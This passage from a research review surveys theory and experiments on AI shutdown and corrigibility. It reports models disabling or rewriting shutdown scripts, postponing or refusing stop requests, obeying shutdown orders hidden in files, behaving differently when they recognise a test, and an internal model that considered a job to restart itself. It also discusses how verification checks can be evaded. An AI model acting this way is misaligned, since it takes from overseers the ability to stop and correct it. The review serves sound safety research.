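Krakovna and Kramar convert a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal. Thorstad rejects this assumption. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. She could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away, but the number of options barely affects the chance that she will walk away, because she has learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may honour them in new ones.

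The objection is strong because modern systems do carry over what they have learned, and this can change the numbers. If training made each goal that favours shutdown thirty times as likely as each of its nine partners, the agent would favour shutdown in 30 out of 39 cases, or 77 per cent. Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood among the assumptions they would like to relax, along with non-negative rewards and a new situation from which the agent cannot reach any state it met in training. *The Veto Variable* adds that the result still relies on an idealisation, now about training-compatible goals instead of optimal agents. Even so, good behaviour in training does not by itself rule out a goal that favours staying on.

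The model also contains no shutdown request. The agent only chooses whether to shut itself down, and people usually want an agent to carry on when nobody has told it to stop. To conclude that the agent would refuse a request, one has to assume that the request would not affect its choice.

### Small changes in the world

Gunter and colleagues start from a more favourable case, in which designers know the agent's reward function and have tested it in one world. The designers want to know whether the agent will still shut down in a slightly different world. Gunter and colleagues call two worlds similar if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. As before, shutting down means entering a safe state.

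Suppose that in the tested world, every policy within ε of the best possible reward reaches a safe state within *N* steps on average. Their Theorem 5.7 implies that in any sufficiently similar world, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a safe state within *N* + 1 steps on average. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that no other state in the new world closely resembles a safe one.

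Their example of an agent that plays dead shows why the theorem needs this condition. It adds a state that looks like shutdown but that the agent has a small chance of leaving at each step, and it redirects every route to shutdown into that state. If the chance is one in a thousand, the agent appears to be off for a thousand steps on average and then resumes work. The change to the world can be arbitrarily small, yet the agent never really shuts down. But after this change, no policy could reach real shutdown. The example therefore describes an agent that exploits a faulty off switch, rather than one that begins to resist a working switch.

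A second theorem covers agents with a fixed policy, such as a language model, and does not assume that they maximise anything. It limits how fast the probability of reaching a safe state can fall as the world changes. For a single safe state, the limit is

(1 − λ)⁻¹ · (1 + (1 − λ)⁻¹)

per unit of change, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is closer to 1 the longer the agent tends to run before it stops. At λ = 0.9 the limit is 110, and at λ = 0.99 it is 10,100. A change of size 0.0001 could then lower the probability by at most about 0.01 in the first case, while in the second the theorem rules out nothing. The measure of change also grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a language model.

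Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use and that their definition of safety is easy to satisfy. Adding a one in a million chance of shutdown to every action makes any world count as safe, since the agent then stops after a million steps on average. Their theorems therefore show that eventual shutdown can be robust to small changes, but leave open whether prompt obedience to a shutdown request can be.

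### A guarantee from ranked objectives

In the near-miss calculations, the margin for error shrank with the cost of interfering. Nayebi's design gets its margin from weights that the designer chooses. The agent has five objectives, in order of importance:

1. Propose an action and wait for the human's approval. This scores +1, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1.
2. Keep the off switch working.
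3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid side effects, measured by an extension of the penalty that Turner and colleagues proposed.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises the sum of the five scores, each multiplied by a weight from α₁ to α₅. If the task score lies between −*B* and *B*, and the smallest possible side-effect penalty is *m*, the guarantee requires the weights to decrease down the list and to satisfy

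α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅,

α₄ > (2*B*/*m*) · α₅.

With *B* = 1 and *m* = 0.5, the weights 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1 meet these conditions. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −40 + 20 + 1 = −19, even if everything else goes perfectly. An agent that waits scores at least 40 − 20 − 10 − 1 = 9, even if it lies, causes side effects and fails at the task. The agent therefore always waits, however poor it thinks the human's judgement is. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and chooses the message with the least impact. The design thus avoids the off-switch game's conclusion that a confident robot should bypass a fallible human.

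Because the margins are wide, the guarantee tolerates some error. For these weights, Nayebi's Theorem 2 limits the chance of a violation to about 0.4 × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned utility, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. If both are 0.01, the chance is at most about 2 per cent.

The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history, including the rare ones where people most need the button. The theorem also measures ε_ctrl by the true utility, so it assumes training has already produced an agent close to the one the designers wanted.

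The extension to longer tasks, which also covers subagents, is much weaker. Each margin must exceed everything the agent could gain or lose later, so the agent must care little about the future. Nayebi writes that, in the best case, suitable weights exist if the agent values each step at less than a third of the one before. His conditions require less than a ninth, because the margin that protects against side effects is at most α₄, while each later step can matter by up to twice the sum of all the weights, which is more than 8α₄. An agent that discounts the future this steeply could hardly plan ahead. The error bound also grows with the number of steps. If each step counts for a twentieth of the one before, the bound for a five-step task multiplies the errors by about 168,000, before accounting for the margins. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but a cap on the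 total reward would also reduce the margins.

The guarantee also depends on whether the agent can change its rewards. The weighted sum of five scores is still a single number, so an agent that could replace the whole sum with a larger constant would do so, by the same argument as in Nayebi's impossibility result. In the cable example, the agent would propose the route and wait, and the button's wiring would be safe only if the person noticed the problem and said no. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still harmful. In his example, the agent waits for approval of an action worth −2, when stopping would be worth −1, and a careless overseer always approves.

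### No checker for every agent

If an attacker or a faulty update changes an agent's objectives, people need to know whether it is still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no program can answer this question correctly for every agent. The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve it for all programs. If a checker could always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave, one could use it to solve the halting problem. For any program, one could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program stops, then run the checker on that agent.

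Later papers apply this reasoning more widely. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Questions about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, remain decidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also uses the theorem and notes that any program has infinitely many variants that compute the same thing, such as versions with extra states that are never reached.

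Stronger checkers have limits too. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program stops. The oracle moves the limit up by exactly one level, because a machine that has it still cannot solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle. Nayebi makes a related argument about methods such as debate, in which AI systems help people check other AI systems.

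These theorems are sound, but they concern checkers that must handle every agent. A cautious checker could approve only the agents it can prove safe, so it would reject some safe agents but never approve an unsafe one. Designers can also structure agents to make the proof easy, as Carey hoped to do with a small piece of verified code. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to agents of this kind.

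*The Law of Stop* (2026) advises regulators on agents that people cannot be sure of stopping from the inside. It recommends permissions that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and external controls that work without its cooperation. None of the theorems shows that every agent needs such controls, but an agent that nobody has managed to certify does need them.

Nayebi gets around the limit by checking only a fixed number of steps. He states that a randomised program can do this in a reasonable time, and that a developer could prove the result to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or its users' records. The method suits periods as long as those in current safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. However, a check that samples runs cannot distinguish a zero chance of misbehaviour from a very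 small one. An agent that disables its shutdown button one step after the check ends would also pass.

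## What tests on trained models show

Sampling an agent's runs cannot prove that it will never interfere with its shutdown, but it can show whether current models behave as the definitions require. It is harder to tell which requirement a test measures. A model that keeps working after a shutdown warning may be refusing to stop, preventing the shutdown, or only trying to submit its work, and most scores do not distinguish between these cases.

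### A notice in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the experiment, each model ran a command to get its next problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

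The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt gave shutdown priority even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

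The high rates fit the running example, in which a designer who ignores shutdown and leaves *s* at 0 gets an agent that chooses Prevent. Thorstad also finds them unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He gives four reasons not to conclude that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single task in a single study, the resistance came largely from one model, and clearer instructions can remove the behaviour. The third reason is the weakest, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted at least 88 per cent of the time until the prompt told them not to.

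The score combines two kinds of behavior. Interfering with the script is a way of preventing shutdown if the model has seen only the notice, since nobody has asked it to stop, but it is a refusal if the prompt also told the model to allow shutdown. The nearest formal definition is Carey and Everitt's obedience, because the score measures whether the run actually ended once the experimenters had set the shutdown in motion. The score does not count failed attempts to interfere.

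### The same task with clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the task and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning as it worked. They scored compliance more strictly, counting a response as compliant only if the model immediately ran the command that would shut it down. With only the notice, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. In some of the others, it tried to submit its answers early or save its results. When instructed in advance to allow shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent.

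In the failures that remained, Gemini sometimes only looked through the files and sometimes tried to disable the shutdown script. Its reasoning in these runs was about finishing the task, or at least not losing its progress. In some runs it issued no command, apparently because it took this to be how to accept shutdown. The team therefore told the model that shutdown took priority over the maths problems and that it should keep running the command. Compliance rose to 100 per cent and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The same instructions removed the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each.

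In another variation, the model received the shutdown instruction only after submitting its answers. All three models complied every time, even without the clearer wording. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did.

This is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but weaker evidence that the models are corrigible. Omohundro's chess robot needs no survival drive to resist being unplugged, because it would resist in order to finish its game. A model that interferes with shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving as the theory predicts. Once it has submitted its answers, shutdown no longer interferes with its task, so a pure task-maximiser would accept shutdown as readily as an obedient agent would.

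The clearer instructions are more informative because they change what the model does while its task is unfinished. Like Barrington's duties, they rank shutdown above the task, however valuable the task is. But the result depends on wording, since the team found the prompts used by Schlatter and colleagues less effective than its own. The team does not claim that its instructions would work in other settings. Even in the setting tested, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

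Tests of newer models show a similar gap between a bare warning and an instruction. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, released on 17 October 2026. The model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning, and in 2 per cent when explicitly told to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, released in August, for its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto. Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026) reports that the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant tests without added safeguards.

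### Stop requests in recorded work

In these experiments, the model learns of an approaching shutdown and can reach the machinery that will carry it out. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, a paper that Thornley co-wrote, test something simpler, which is whether a model stops when someone tells it to. Their method works in three steps:

1. They record an agent at work, or take an existing recording.
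2. They cut the recording at a chosen point and insert a shutdown request, such as an order from a human overseer or a warning that the budget is nearly spent.
3. They give the model the recording up to that point and score its response.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for the request's digital signature to be checked, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Stopping without a check counts as compliance, while postponing, refusing, or carrying on with the task counts as non-compliance.

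Seven models received six requests at each of ten points in 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Overall non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

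These rates are far below the 40 per cent in Concordia's tests, and the highest rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 8.5 per cent. The two studies may have used different versions of that model, and their tasks differ. Still, a model could plausibly obey most direct orders to stop but interfere with a shutdown it has only heard about, so a low rate on one test is poor evidence that the rate on the other will be low.

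### Reasons for carrying on

A separate model labelled the reason that each non-compliant response gave. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of these responses. Most of those came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. On SWE-bench, the models gave no reason in 52 per cent of non-compliant responses and said the work was nearly finished in 14 per cent. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that one request was genuine, then postponed shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. It treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry.

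On SWE-chat, the model put the task first in 26 per cent of non-compliant responses. In another 18.5 per cent, it agreed to stop, asked for no extra time and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose the option to postpone. The headline non-compliance rate includes this second group, so part of it reflects confusion about the options.

Two other patterns suggest that unfinished work matters. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, where claims that the task was almost done were more common. Non-compliance did not always rise, however. On Terminal-Bench it was highest in the middle, and Qwen's fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent over the course of the recordings. The models also complied most often, on all three sets of recordings, when the request said that the task had been cancelled and their changes would not be used,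 in which case an agent protecting the value of its task would have no reason to resist.

Biyani and colleagues' test comes closer than the others to Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. They insert the request themselves, so they can see how a model responds even if nothing it did would have led anyone to ask. However, they block the model's commands without shutting anything down. In terms of Carey and Everitt's chain, they observe the later action *D₂* but not the shutdown *S*, so a model that had left a subagent running would pass. In SWE-chat, another model may have done the earlier work, so the test does not always follow from the tested model's own early action *D₁*.

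Biyani and colleagues also point out that a model could manipulate its operator into never requesting a shutdown and still score as fully compliant. They suggest testing whether a model prevents shutdown by putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, as Schlatter and colleagues did.

### Requests that anyone could have sent

In the formal models, the agent simply observes whether a request has been made, but a deployed model reads text, some of which may come from an attacker. Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues tested the same six requests on the two benchmarks with no trusted operator and no way to verify a request. They also hid a shutdown order in 32 files and query results that each model read during its Terminal-Bench tasks. The right response to the hidden order was to keep working.

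| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

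Without a check that requests were genuine, the models that complied most readily with real requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with a false one. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests but no signed ones, so much of its apparent disobedience was probably distrust. Distrust cannot explain every failure, however, because 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

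A model that also stops for forged orders can satisfy obedience, because obedience concerns only what happens when the human asks for a shutdown. Such a model would still fail Thornley's requirement to pursue its goals competently. The signature serves the same purpose as Hudson's designated channels, which specify whose corrections the agent should accept.

### Matching scores to definitions

Some researchers score what a model writes about shutdown instead of what it does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) covers cases where a user is considering shutting down or replacing an AI system, either the model itself or another tool. Its scoring guide counts a response as misaligned if it argues against the shutdown with practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of the transition, that serve to avoid shutdown. This is a test of prevention,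 since the user has not yet decided. But a true warning about the transition could use the same words as a self-serving one, and a user needs true warnings to decide well.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a broader category of resistance, which includes pleading, delaying, refusing, asking for backups and stating a wish to continue. A model that said it would rather keep running but stopped when told to would count as resisting under this category and as obedient under Carey and Everitt's definition.

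| Test | What counts against the model | Prevent or refuse? | Does it separate out finishing the task? | Nearest definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | Answering more problems after the notice | Both, merged | No | Obedience, judged by whether the run ends |
| DeepMind's follow-up | Any response except the command that triggers shutdown | Both, merged | No, saving or submitting work also counts | Obedience, judged by the next step |
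| Biyani and colleagues | Postponing, refusing or working on after a request | Refuse | Only through the reasons the model states | Obedience, judged by the reply |
| *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* | Arguing against a shutdown under discussion | Prevent | No | Thornley's ban on preventing a press |
| *Mass Producing Training Data* | Any resistance in words | Both, merged | No | None |
| Cullen and colleagues | Accepting worse work at each run length for a later shutdown | Prevent | No, paying also raises the average score | Thornley's Neutrality |

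Only the DReST experiments of Cullen and colleagues test neutrality directly. Hudson's experiment, in which models could switch off a monitor, also tests prevention. None of these tests measures vigilance, since measuring it would require a human who has to notice when the agent should stop.

### Incentives, intentions and conduct outside the test

A model that rarely resists shutdown in tests may still have an incentive to resist. In the running example with *s* = 8, the agent leaves the button alone only because of the penalty for interfering, so a test would have to reduce that penalty to reveal the incentive. A model may also stop because it has not found a way to interfere.

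Intention is even harder to establish. Biyani and colleagues collected the reasons that the models wrote, and they stress that their labels do not establish motives. Ward and colleagues' test is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. DeepMind's variation with the late shutdown comes close to this. The resistance disappeared when the answers had already been submitted, which suggests that the models had intended to finish the task. A closer match would be to promise a model in the middle of its work that someone else will complete the task after the shutdown.

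Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When DeepMind instructed Gemini in advance to allow shutdown, the model raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle in 89 per cent of the non-compliant cases. Fangcun reported that DeepSeek's model often appeared to recognise that it was under evaluation. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, their average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for real deployment transcripts. The SWE-chat developer sessions are therefore the more realistic test, though these estimates are only indirect evidence of what the tested models recognised.

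Biyani and colleagues add that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and only in software work. A model might resist more strongly for a goal it acquired in training. Obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense has to hold even in untested situations.

A score based only on actions could miss that a model considered restarting itself after a shutdown, as one did during ordinary use. The Chinese news report *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was working as a research assistant when it read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but dropped the idea, saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. With the key, it completed the move to the new environment itself.

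The rejected plan was a way to prevent shutdown, and the warning was a form of assistance. The shutdown was a side effect of an update, so the case does not show what the model would have done if people had decided to stop it. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour did not amount to misalignment, but that a model that thinks about shutdowns and prepares for them could make other incidents more serious.
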